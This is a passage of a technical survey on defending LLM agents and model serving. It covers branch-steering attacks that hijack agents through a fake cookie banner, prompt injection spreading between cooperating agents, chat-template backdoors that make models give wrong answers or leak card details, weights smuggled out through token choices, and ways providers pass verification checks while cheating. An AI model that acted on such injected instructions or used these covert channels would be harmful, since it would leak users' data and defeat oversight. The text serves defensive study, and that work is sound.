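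They report that the agent retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, the agent completed 62 of 109 tasks (57%) when a task counted as complete if any of five plans worked. With one plan per task, it completed 31 (28%).

For the small open model UI-TARS, the paper reports a 19% improvement over the unprotected agent, from 24.4% of tasks completed to 29.0%. The 29.0% figure allows three plans per task and includes 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as successful by default. With one plan per task and those 30 tasks still included, the protected agent completes 22.0%, slightly fewer than the unprotected agent. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

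### Branch steering

A program with many branches gives an attacker more execution paths to choose from. In branch steering, hostile data makes the quarantined model report something false, so the interpreter follows a harmful branch already in the program.

Plans for most web tasks include a branch for dismissing cookie banners. Foerster and colleagues made an advertisement that looked like a cookie banner. When the program queried the vision model for the banner's position, the model returned the position of the advertisement's button, and the agent clicked it, which opened the attacker's site. Every action was in the plan, so the attack did not violate control-flow integrity.

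Two extra checks failed to stop such attacks reliably. One compared the screen with the page's underlying structure. It recognised simple advertisements by a frame named "Advertisement", but in another common format the attacker could replace that frame. The other used a second vision model, which was unreliable at distinguishing fake banners from real ones and was also defeated by small changes to an advertisement's pixels. More elaborate plans, such as those that move money, are harder to steer because the attacker may need several false answers that are consistent with each other.

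*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRA, a system that limits what each branch can do instead of trying to recognise false answers. Before COBRA reads any untrusted data, a trusted model lists the websites, tools and values that each branch may use. Two proxies then check outgoing web requests and tool calls against the current branch's list. The effect of a click is usually visible in the web request it triggers, though not in the click itself. Clicking the fake banner would trigger a request to an unlisted site, which the proxy would block. If the plan needs an important value that only an untrusted page could supply, COBRA asks the user for it in advance.

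| Agent | Successful attacks on STEER-Bench |
|---|---|
| A single model that observes and acts in turn | 67 of 74 (90.5%) |
| Foerster and colleagues' two-model agent | 65 of 74 (87.8%) |
| COBRA | 0 of 199 |

COBRA kept 97% of its performance on tasks without an attack. When Zingrillo and colleagues switched off the protection that each test targeted, 174 of the 199 attacks succeeded. They designed this benchmark themselves, but COBRA also blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from four other benchmarks.

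COBRA cannot verify whether a branch's condition is true, and it does not count how often the agent repeats a permitted request. For a website without an approved description of its operations, it checks only the site's address, so a steered agent could still do harm on a permitted site. It also does not cover actions that send no web request or tool call, such as deleting a local file with the mouse.

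### Several agents working together

Untrusted data can end up being treated as trusted when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three agents, all running CaMeL, to message Julie on Slack with a summary of job applicants. The database contained a hostile instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

The database agent and the coordinating agent both followed their original plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary, including the hostile instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it wrote a plan that also emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any such group of agents with a tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow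 integrity, even if every agent has it individually.

The fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends to another into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of variables, which it cannot. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and it keeps the labels on the variables.

They tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each, with CaMeL's policies turned off:

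| Arrangement | Average attack success | Change in completed tasks on a separate benchmark, AssetOpsBench |
|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% | – |
| Each agent runs CaMeL separately | 0.2% | −21.6 percentage points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | A further −3.2 points |

For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 points and a further 0.85. Every attack that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents crossed from one agent to another. However, the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance, and one model resisted all of them without any defence. The zero for multi-CaMeL is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against attackers who adapt, and they could still use branch steering.

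### A proof of noninterference

CaMeL's designers did not prove that its labels work. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes several ways in which the labels fail. Suppose a variable called "rich" starts as true, and a plan sets it to false if the user's secret bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if that assignment runs, so when the balance is high, the variable stays public and true. The plan can then send an email whose arrival reveals that the balance is high.

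A second leak comes from the loop that retries failed plans. This loop runs outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocks a plan can depend on a secret, so each attempt can leak one bit, and repeated attempts can leak the whole secret.

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents that labels every value, including code a model writes during the run. They used Lean to prove noninterference, which means that if two runs differ only in data an observer may not see, the observer gets the same results from both. This prevents secrets from affecting public values and untrusted data from affecting trusted values.

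Two complications make the exact theorem weaker. Language models are random, so it compares probabilities instead of single results. A run may also fail to finish, and whether it finishes may depend on the hidden data. If the two runs fail to finish with probabilities a and b, the observer's two distributions differ by at most

(a + b)/2.

If the two runs fail 2% and 4% of the time, for example, the probability of any result can differ between them by at most 3 percentage points. If both runs always finish, their results have identical distributions. The theorem holds whatever the model writes, and it applies to the same interpreter that calls the model in practice.

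Strict labels would block many useful tasks, so LLMbda lets a program "endorse" an untrusted value, or mark it as trusted. For example, the quarantined model might sort an email into one of n fixed categories. If the program endorses the category and uses it as the subject of a reply, the email's author controls at most log₂ n bits of the subject. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing untrusted values cannot expose secrets.

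They compared an LLMbda agent with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each task three times with GPT-5.2:

| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|
| LLMbda agent | 36 of 48 |
| CaMeL without policies | 32 of 48 |
| CaMeL with policies | 18 of 48 |

With so few tasks, the difference between the first two rows is within the margin of error. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded. In both cases, the user had told the agent to pay a bill as described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Forbidding endorsement blocks this attack, but with Qwen3.7-plus it also reduced completed tasks from 36 to 30. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the plan contained no action that the attacker could use, so control-flow integrity was enough.

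### Security relative to a model that never obeys

Dongol (2026) argues in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that noninterference is too strong for many useful agents. Suppose Alice wants her assistant to answer emailed meeting requests with her free times. An attacker can send a meeting request too, and the reply will depend on Alice's private calendar. Noninterference forbids such replies, although Alice asked for them. She could write a policy listing what the assistant may reveal, but she would need one for every task.

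Dongol instead compares the agent with a hypothetical reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker who can use it to tell two secrets apart could also do so with the reference agent. An agent that obeys an injected instruction to send the calendar can still meet this definition, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same information. It does not meet the definition if it obeys an injected instruction to include a password reset code, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

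Dongol proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that one simple defence makes every plan relatively secure. When the agent first reads untrusted data, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call, that when the model obeys does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses, and that the attacker cannot observe timing. If the monitor withdraws the tools later, the model may obey an injection before they are gone. The defence prevents the agent from completing any task that needs one of those tools after the first read.

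In two-model designs without labels, the quarantined model can copy private notes into an answer that the plan then sends to the attacker. Labels like CaMeL's stop this, but in Dongol's example they also block the honest reply. They can also miss leaks through branches. If the plan sends the attacker "1" or "0" depending on the quarantined model's answer, both messages pass the check because they are public, but a hostile answer can depend on a secret and reveal one bit of it. Dongol did not analyse CaMeL's strict mode, which is designed to prevent this.

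Relative security can miss large leaks. Suppose an agent deliberately lets anyone guess a secret code and answers only "right" or "wrong". For any two codes, some guess would tell them apart, so an injection that reveals the whole code still counts as relatively secure, although an honest agent would reveal very little in one reply. Dongol defines a stricter version that rejects this case. Both versions cover only leaks, so they don't address an injection that deletes files without revealing anything.

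### What remains trusted

These designs still rely on several parts:

- **The user's request.** The planner follows it completely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that an attacker may trick a user into entering a harmful prompt. They suggest screening requests for suspicious phrases, but this checks only whether a request looks plausible.
- **The planner.** In CaMeL, only the policies limit a harmful plan. In LLMbda, a plan that endorses nothing cannot break the label rules even if the planner is hostile. If it may endorse values, the planner is back in the TCB for integrity.
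- **The interpreter.** It must track labels correctly and carry out only what the plan says. Even then, a plan's visible behaviour can leak data. Tallam and Miller give the example of a loop that contacts a website as many times as a secret number, which the site's access log then reveals.
- **The labels.** Somebody has to decide which sources are trusted. A user's calendar may seem safe, but Dongol notes that it isn't a trusted source if outsiders can add invitations.
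- **The policies.** These include CaMeL's rules for each tool and COBRA's limits on each branch.

The quarantined model is part of the TCB for the accuracy of the data it extracts, though not for restricting the agent to planned actions. If it misreads a delivery date of 15 March as 15 May, the customer gets the wrong date even if the plan, labels and policies all work correctly.

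## Checking that the declared model produced the answer

Most of the checks described so far rely on the target model at some point. A customer who uses that model through an API cannot see the machine that runs it, and the provider could save money by:

- running a smaller model, or the right model with less precise weights
- skipping some layers, or ignoring the earlier part of a long conversation
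- accepting a drafter's tokens without verifying them
- returning an old answer to a similar question.

An intruder on the machine could do the same things or write the reply themselves. This is rarely detectable from the text of the reply. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites evidence that statistical tests of an API's replies fail when the provider substitutes another model on 20% of requests or fewer.

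Four kinds of check can do better. They differ mainly in what the person checking needs and what they have to trust.

| Method | What the checker needs | What the checker trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Run the whole model in a TEE | The expected hash of the software and weights | The hardware makers, the serving software and the physical security of the machine |
| Use a TEE to check an ordinary GPU | The expected hash of the software and weights | The processor's TEE and the checking code |
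| Run the model again | The weights, the full prompt and the sampling seed | The checker's own machine and an accurate log |
| Cryptographic proof | A published commitment, the request, the reply and the proof | Cryptographic assumptions and the verifying program |

All four establish which computation produced an answer, but not whether the answer is right or safe. If the declared model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, or follows an instruction hidden in a document, its answer will still pass.

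### Running the whole model in a TEE

The software in a TEE can hash the model's weights as it loads them and include the hash in an attestation, so the customer can identify the weights without seeing them. Unlike AEGIS, which needs only a small relay in its TEE, this approach puts all the serving software in the TEE, so a bug in the sampler or the cache can still change the answer.

The GPU needs protection too. Some GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own TEE. Song cites measurements in which using the TEE reduced the H100's throughput by 15.4% when it handled one request at a time, but by 2.9% when it handled 64 at once. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that TEE support is inconsistent across other kinds of AI chip.

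In 2025, researchers broke several current TEEs with cheap hardware. In the Battering RAM attack, a device costing about $50 between the processor and its memory redirected memory accesses on Intel and AMD servers. The TEE.fail attack used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record encrypted traffic to newer DDR5 memory. Because the encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, the attackers could recognise repeated values and work out secret keys, including keys used to sign Intel's attestations.

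An attacker with such a key can sign a false statement that a machine is running the right model in a TEE. These attacks require physical access, which Intel and AMD exclude from the threats their TEEs are designed to resist. Attestation therefore protects better against remote intruders, who lack that access, than against a dishonest provider that owns its machines. It is more convincing if a separate cloud company controls the building, because the provider would then need that company's help.

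### Using a TEE to check an ordinary GPU

Slalom, published by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh in 2018, runs a neural network on a processor's TEE and an untrusted GPU. The TEE runs the simple steps itself and sends the matrix multiplications to the GPU. It verifies each product with Freivalds' check, using whole numbers to avoid rounding differences.

This division of work suits image-recognition networks better than language models. In attention, a language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, turns each resulting score s into a weight eˢ, and uses the weights to average the earlier tokens' values. For a prompt of 6,000 tokens, the full table of scores has 36 million entries for each attention head, and each layer has many heads. With Slalom's approach, the GPU would have to send every score to the TEE and wait for the weights.

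*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriAttn, which leaves this work on the GPU and verifies the results in the TEE. To check the weights, the TEE secretly chooses a whole number for each score, raises each weight to the power of its secret number, and multiplies the results. For example, if two scores are 1 and 2, their weights should be e¹ and e². With secret numbers 3 and 1, the product should be (e¹)³ × (e²)¹ = e⁵, whose natural logarithm is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. If the GPU doubled the first weight and halved the second, the logarithm would be too large by 3 ln 2 − ln 2 ≈ 1.39. The TEE computes one logarithm for each row of the table instead of thousands of exponentials.

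The other check is a version of Freivalds' method for rounded numbers. It replaces the random zeros and ones with numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and it accepts differences up to a tolerance ε. Let d be the size of the largest error in any row of the product (the square root of the sum of its squared errors). One round then accepts the wrong product with probability at most

2Φ(ε/d) − 1,

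where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If d is ten times the tolerance, this is about 8%, and ten independent rounds reduce it to about one in 100 billion. If d is only half the tolerance, the bound is about 95% for one round and still 63% for ten. A hostile GPU can therefore make small changes that the TEE is likely to accept.

Chen and colleagues set the tolerance at twice the largest difference they had seen in honest runs. The checks caught every inserted error in 4,000 trials and rejected none of 4,000 honest results. The inserted errors changed numbers by at least 1% at random positions, so the test doesn't show what an attacker could do with smaller errors aimed at close decisions between two tokens.

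VeriAttn produced the first token of a reply to a 6,000-token prompt 3.1 to 5.2 times faster than running the whole model in the processor's TEE. For outputs of 10,000 tokens, it was 2.2 to 3.2 times faster per token. It was 3.9 to 5.4 times faster than the older Slalom-style approach, which was therefore slower than not using the GPU at all. The comparison did not include an unprotected GPU, so the total slowdown from verification is unclear.

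VeriAttn protects only integrity, so the GPU's owner can still read the prompts and weights. The processor's TEE also remains exposed to physical attacks like TEE.fail.

### Running the model again

An auditor who has the weights can check a reply without a TEE by running the model on the prompt and the whole reply in a single pass, which computes the probabilities at every position. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, estimate that processing text this way is usually 3 to 10 times faster than generating it.

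The auditor has to allow for small rounding differences, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. The order depends on the hardware and on which requests the server processes together.

TOPLOC, one method of this kind, has the provider send a fingerprint of the model's internal numbers with each reply. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, according to Song. The auditor recomputes the numbers and checks them against the fingerprint. But as Rinberg and colleagues point out, a provider can generate any text, run the declared model over it and send the resulting fingerprint. The fingerprint therefore shows only that the declared model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A provider could still save money this way, since processing finished text takes less compute than generating it.

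To check who chose the tokens, the auditor also needs the sampling seed, the number that determines all the sampler's random choices. Suppose the target model gives Monday, Tuesday and Friday probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the seed produces the random number 0.72. One common sampler assigns Monday the range from 0 to 0.6, Tuesday 0.6 to 0.9, and Friday the rest, so the reply should say Tuesday. A rounding difference that moves the first boundary from 0.6 to 0.601 would not change this result. But if the random number were 0.6005, the same difference would change the result from Tuesday to Monday, so a machine faithfully running the target model could output either.

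Token-DiFR, developed by Karvonen and colleagues, scores each token by how likely rounding alone is to explain the provider's choice. Rinberg and colleagues report that 300 tokens were enough to distinguish the declared model almost perfectly from a version with its weights reduced to 4 bits. The provider doesn't need to send any extra data as long as the auditor already knows the seed.

The provider must not be able to choose the seed after seeing the request. If it wanted "Friday" in the reply, it could try seeds until one produced it, which would take about ten attempts. To prevent this, the provider can commit to a secret key in advance and derive the seed from that key and a fresh number sent by the customer. FlashProve-Next also adds a fresh number from the provider. Song acknowledges that the provider can search for a number that produces the reply it wants, and excludes this attack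 from the guarantee.

Customers of a closed model cannot run it themselves to check an answer. In Jin and colleagues' system, AFTune, the provider records the model's internal numbers at intervals between layers and sends the customer hashes of them. The customer later picks a block of layers, and a TEE on the provider's side recomputes it and compares the result with the record. The TEE needs to hold only one block at a time, and the weights never leave the provider. AFTune can check important answers only after delivery, so an agent may already have acted on a bad one.

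### Hiding stolen weights in the choice of tokens

Re-execution can also limit theft of a model's weights. An intruder who controls the server running a valuable model can hide its weights in its replies, even if all other routes out of the building are closed. Wherever several tokens would sound natural, the intruder chooses among them to encode data for an accomplice. The text reads normally, so a filter for strange wording will not detect the hidden data.

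Rinberg and colleagues propose an isolated verification server that re-runs a secret random sample of requests with a trusted copy of the model. Another trusted system logs every request, reply and seed. Fixing the seed leaves the sampler almost no freedom, and in their experiments rounding left more than one acceptable token at only about 2% of positions. If two tokens are acceptable at each of those positions, a 500-token reply can carry roughly 10 hidden bits, one at each. Without the check, each token could carry up to about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

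For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of honest tokens received the worst possible score, so treating every such token as an attack would cause many false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues therefore also check how highly the model ranked the token. They call a token with a bad score suspicious if it is among the model's top R choices and dangerous if it ranks lower. They count each suspicious token as a possible leak of log₂ R bits.

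On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this method left an intruder less than 0.5% of the original capacity for smuggling out data, which slows a theft by a factor of at least 200. Smuggling out a 1-terabyte model in about a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper reports the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 0.01 in the abstract and as 0.01% in the list of contributions.

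The measurements cover four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and replies to 500 prompts from ordinary chats. The experiments used no draft model. The bound is conservative in assuming that the intruder can use every acceptable token without arousing suspicion. But an accomplice can send prompts designed to create more close decisions, and Rinberg and colleagues say that nobody knows how much this would help.

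Random sampling is more useful here than against a single altered answer, because the thief has to send many messages. Stealing a terabyte takes at least 500 million 2-kilobyte messages, so a server that rechecked one message in a million would examine about 500 of them. Detection also has to lead to action, such as blocking the reply or limiting the account's traffic.

The scheme relies on the verification server, the log and the secrecy of the sample. It doesn't cover signals sent through timing. The verification server holds another copy of the weights, so it needs even stronger protection than the machine it checks. That protection is easier to provide because the server can be slow and mostly disconnected from the network.

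### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A cryptographic proof lets a customer check a computation without the weights or trusted hardware, but complete proofs are slow. Song says that FlashProve, an earlier system, can prove a reply from a model with 400 billion parameters, but that this takes each GPU about 72 times as long as processing the prompt normally. FlashProve also proves a whole-number version of the model, whose answers can differ from those produced by the rounded arithmetic that providers use.

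*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much lighter method, in which the provider commits to the model's internal numbers and later reveals those the customer asks for. For LLaMA2, this added 0.97% to the provider's running time, and checking took 0.12% as long as running the model. The commitment prevents the provider from changing its record later, but Baser and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish where the numbers came from. The method protects against wrong answers only statistically, and it requires a trusted party to set it up and keep a value secret.

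FlashProve-Next combines a commitment with proofs of randomly chosen parts of the computation:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, number formats, hidden instructions, sampling key and permitted rounding errors. It does this once for each model, along with a proof that the commitment is well formed.
2. The model answers a request in the usual way, while additional software records the inputs and outputs of its main operations.
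3. When the reply is finished, the provider commits to this record. A hash of the commitment, the request and the reply then determines which parts to check.
4. The provider creates a zero-knowledge proof that the selected operations used the committed weights and stayed within the permitted rounding error, and that the selected tokens followed the sampling rule.
5. Anyone with the published commitment, the request and the reply can verify the proof on an ordinary processor.

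The customer's request includes a fresh random number, so an old reply and its proof cannot pass as new. Draft models are allowed only if the target model draws its own token at each position and compares it with the draft model's proposal. The standard acceptance rule does not work here because, under that rule, the seed alone does not determine the output token.

### Tolerance and its loopholes

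Each check starts from the recorded inputs of one operation, so rounding errors from earlier operations do not build up. The permitted error depends on how the hardware rounds that operation. In one set of tests on two small models, none of the 392,928 blocks computed with the declared model exceeded the permitted error. When Song reduced the weights to 8 bits, every affected matrix multiplication exceeded it.

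The provider's settings must match the published rounding rules. With PyTorch's default setting, 2,268 of 3,024 honest results from two types of operation exceeded the limit, some by a factor of 31. Changing this setting and using more precise final scores fixed the problem and slowed the server by 1–3%.

Checking operations separately also created a loophole. Any matrix multiplied by zero gives zero, so a provider could skip a layer, record zeros as its inputs and pass the checks. In one test, skipping every second layer this way saved 38% of the computation, but only 0.01% of the computation counted as bad. FlashProve-Next now also checks the operations that fed into the selected one, up to three levels back, which raised the share counted as bad to 98.7%.

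Some shortcuts still pass the check. A provider could erase the model's internal record of the earlier text at one layer, which Song estimates could save about 70% of the work of processing that text. Nobody has measured how much this would harm the answers. A provider could also ignore earlier tokens that receive very little attention. In tests with 16,000 to 32,000 tokens of context, this could have saved up to 19–37% of the computation while staying within the rounding limits, if the provider already knew which tokens mattered least.

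### The chance of catching a substitution

Suppose a share σ of the computation is bad. One random check misses it with probability 1 − σ, and k independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. The chance of catching it is therefore

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

If half the computation is bad, ten checks catch it 99.9% of the time. FlashProve-Next uses far more because the provider can retry. The provider can change a random value in its commitment, which changes the hash and therefore which parts are checked, and create the full proof only when the checks miss the bad parts. With σ = 0.5 and 105 checks, each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so the chance that any of 2⁶⁴ attempts succeeds is at most 2⁻⁴¹.

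The system makes 105 checks in each of three groups: the work on the input, the work on the reply and the choice of tokens. Separate groups are necessary because a long prompt can make the reply a small share of the computation. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, the reply accounts for about 5%, so a provider could generate the whole reply with a cheap model and stay far below a single 50% limit covering all three groups.

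The default thresholds are 50% in each group, so a valid proof establishes only that fewer than half of the tokens broke the sampling rule. A provider could substitute 49% of the tokens and still meet that condition, and Song warns that a provider could get such replies accepted every time.

The spot checks are stricter than this warning implies, because one bad token in the sample makes the proof fail. If 49% of the tokens are substituted, the chance of passing 105 checks is 0.51¹⁰⁵, or about 2⁻¹⁰². Smaller substitutions are the more practical danger. The table applies the same formula to the choice of tokens. It also covers FlashProve-Next's other mode, in which the customer supplies the random number after the provider has committed, so the provider has only one attempt. In this mode, the system makes 51 checks in each group.

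| Share of tokens substituted | Average attempts to pass 105 checks, if the provider can retry | Chance of passing 51 checks, if the customer supplies the random number |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 5 × 10³⁰ | About 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 20% | 15 billion | About 1 in 90,000 |
| 10% | 64,000 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 3 | 60% |

A provider can make billions of attempts fairly easily, since each one requires little more than computing some hashes. Customers who care about substitutions well below half should therefore supply the random number themselves. Alternatively, the provider can lower the thresholds, but at 10% the system needs 691 checks in each group, and proofs take about 6.6 times the resources.

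Neither mode reliably detects a change to a single important word. If the provider changes one token in a 500-token reply, such as a delivery date, 51 checks catch it about 10% of the time. Song designed the system to catch providers that save a lot of computation, and explicitly excludes small changes to the text.

### Proving and checking times

| Model | Checks in total | Time to create the proof | Time to verify it |
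|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, first version of the system | 315 | 65 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Qwen3-0.6B, newer version on a larger GPU | 153 | 9.5 minutes | 10.8 seconds |
| Qwen3-4B, newer version | 6 | 4.6 minutes | 7.2 seconds |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, one component only | – | 1.5 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

These results do not show how the time needed grows with model size. The test on Qwen3-4B was faster than the tests on the smaller model because it made only six checks. Two of these covered the choice of tokens, so a reply with half its tokens substituted would pass both a quarter of the time. The test on Qwen3-30B-A3B covered some matrix calculations, revealed the weights involved and did not link the result to the reply.

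For Qwen3-0.6B, creating the proof in the first version took about 1,000 times as long as generating the reply, and in the newer version about 100 times as long. Song therefore suggests that providers commit to every reply but prove only a random 1%. This could expose a provider that cheats routinely, but most customers would receive no proof for the answer they rely on.

Recording the computation also slows the server. With Qwen3-4B, throughput fell by 1% for single short requests and by 13% for groups of eight long ones.

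### Assumptions behind the proofs

The published commitment fixes one set of weights, but it doesn't show that those weights are any good. A provider could advertise a powerful model but commit to a weaker one from the start, and every proof would still be valid. Customers can test the model's quality themselves, and the proofs give them some assurance that later answers come from the same model.

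Customers also rely on the program that verifies the proofs. Song used Lean to check many of the mathematical arguments behind FlashProve-Next, but has not proved that the proof-building code matches the formal description. The security argument also assumes that certain hash functions behave almost like random ones. One of them, Poseidon2, dates from 2023 and is designed to need little computation inside proofs. If somebody found a serious weakness in it, a provider might be able to forge proofs.

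Such assumptions can fail. Many systems relied on the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 before researchers found different inputs with the same hash, for MD5 in 2004 and SHA-1 in 2017. The Flame spyware, discovered in 2012, used the weakness in MD5 to pass as software signed by Microsoft. TEE attestations, signed replies and the MACs on cached blocks also depend on cryptography, so replacing trusted hardware or a trusted gateway with a mathematical check still leaves cryptographic assumptions in the TCB.

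## What stays trusted in a complete pipeline

Most of the checks described so far start from a finished prompt, a loaded model and a running program. A fault in whatever produced these changes what the checks compare against, so they can all pass while the answer is wrong.

| Part | What can go wrong | Why later checks miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | It swaps the numbers of two words | The checks compare token numbers, not words |
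| Prompt template | It adds hidden instructions | The target model really does give the resulting answer |
| Serving engine | It alters probabilities, cached data or the check itself | The checks run inside it |
| Weight loader | It loads the wrong weights, or runs code that came with them | The altered model becomes the standard of comparison |
| Keys | A thief signs forgeries or reads traffic | The forgeries carry valid signatures |
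| Policy files | They permit a harmful action | The monitor applies whatever rules it finds |

Suppose somebody edits the online shop's tokenizer file so that it swaps "Monday" and "Tuesday" when the software turns tokens back into words. The target model outputs the token number for "Monday", but the customer reads "Tuesday". Verifying a drafter's proposals or rerunning the model wouldn't reveal the error, because both work with token numbers. The shop can detect the edit by comparing the file's hash with that of the developer's original.

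Keys can leak through ordinary logging. LiteLLM (2026), which makes a widely used open-source API gateway, reported that its logs could include customers' keys in plain text when a custom safety filter returned the whole request.

A policy file can fail without anyone editing the rules. In Claude Code, users can install a script that checks each tool call before it runs. Crosley notes that a mistyped path in the settings file silently disables the check. If the script crashes or takes too long, the call continues through the normal approval process, so it runs in a session that approves everything automatically. By contrast, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults requires that no action run unless a rule has allowed it.

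### Altered chat templates

Open models usually come with their own chat template, a small program that formats prompts. Many people run these models from GGUF files, which pack the weights, tokenizer and template together. Model developers usually release only full-precision weights, and other people make and share the smaller GGUF versions.

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) changed only the template in such files, adding fewer than ten lines. When a user's message contained "please answer precisely", the template inserted a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% across 18 models. Without the trigger phrase, the altered template produced a prompt identical to the original's, so ordinary testing would not reveal the change. The attack also worked in all four serving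 engines they tried.

In another test, a payment form triggered the attack. A web-browsing agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker's server in all four trials, then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, the attack succeeded 61% and 69% of the time with two models and 19% with a third, which often ran out of tokens while reasoning. A defence that marks outside data as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the hidden instruction was in the system message, where the operator's instructions normally go.

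A tool monitor could still block the request to the attacker's server. In another of the attacks, a coding agent inserted a link to a malicious script into the web page it was building. A monitor would do less against this attack because most policies allow a coding agent to edit its own project.

The poisoned files passed every automated scan on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. The researchers made these files themselves, so the results do not show how common such files are. Reviewing templates still looks feasible, because Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among more than 1.8 million GGUF files on the site. An operator can also compare a template with the developer's original, even when the compressed weights no longer match any hash the developer published.

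A template can do more damage if the engine lets it run arbitrary code. CERT/CC (2026), a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, warned that SGLang's function for reordering search results processed templates without a sandbox. An attacker could therefore use a malicious model file to take over the server. CERT/CC received no reply from SGLang's maintainers, but Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected. A sandbox stops this attack but not the hidden instructions, which use only ordinary template features.

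### Flaws in serving engines

Some models come with their own Python code. vLLM has a setting that is meant to block such code, so an operator who uses that setting expects a downloaded model to be only data. OSV's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes how vLLM ran some of this code at start-up without checking the setting.

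Another OSV entry describes two files in vLLM that always passed "true" for this setting, even if the operator had chosen "false". A hostile model's code could therefore run before the engine had checked any tokens. Fixes for two earlier flaws did not cover these files because they were on different code paths. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists the flaw as starting in version 0.10.1 and ending with 0.18.0.

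Receiving data can be just as dangerous. Python's pickle format turns objects into bytes for storage or transmission, but a pickled message can contain instructions that run when the receiver unpacks it. vLLM unpacked pickled messages from the network in two systems for moving KV caches between machines, according to OSV's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025) and *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via PyNcclPipe Communication Service* (2025). A MAC on the cached block would not help if the worker unpacked the message before checking the MAC.

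Ordinary users can exploit some flaws. OSV (2026) describes one, CVE-2025-62164, that let anyone with access to the affected API crash the vLLM server and possibly run code on it.

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traced one dangerous use of pickle through several engines. Oligo first found it in Meta's Llama Stack, then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. The vulnerable SGLang file began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Most of the projects fixed the flaw, but Oligo called SGLang's fixes incomplete.

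This copying weakens the common defence of running the same request on two engines and comparing the answers, which helps only if an attacker needs a different flaw in each engine.

### Compromised gateway packages

Attackers compromised LiteLLM's packages twice in 2026. On March 24 they published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main site for Python packages. The versions were online for about 40 minutes and searched for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the compromise probably began with Trivy, a scanner for security flaws that LiteLLM ran in its build process. Running Trivy there made it part of the TCB.

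Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected, because the image specified exact package versions. LiteLLM then built a new release process with isolated environments and began signing its container images.

On October 21 that process itself published a malicious version, 1.107.0. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, reconstruct the attack:

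1. In May, somebody accidentally put the master key to an internal tool in a public code repository. LiteLLM removed the file but did not revoke the key.
2. On October 10, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and steal an access token with full control of LiteLLM's code repositories.
3. With that token, the attacker stole the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to make the release process fetch its code from a hostile repository but could not get the change approved. They then used the first token to switch off the approval rule.
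5. They started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

Approving a release normally required an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The relaxed rule follows Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key principle, which offers no protection when one attacker has both keys. An attacker with the full-control token could have removed the original rule too.

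The malicious release was on PyPI for about two hours. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The number of victims is unknown, since one organisation may download a package many times. Microsoft found that the malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for a program that never used LiteLLM (Martin, 2026).

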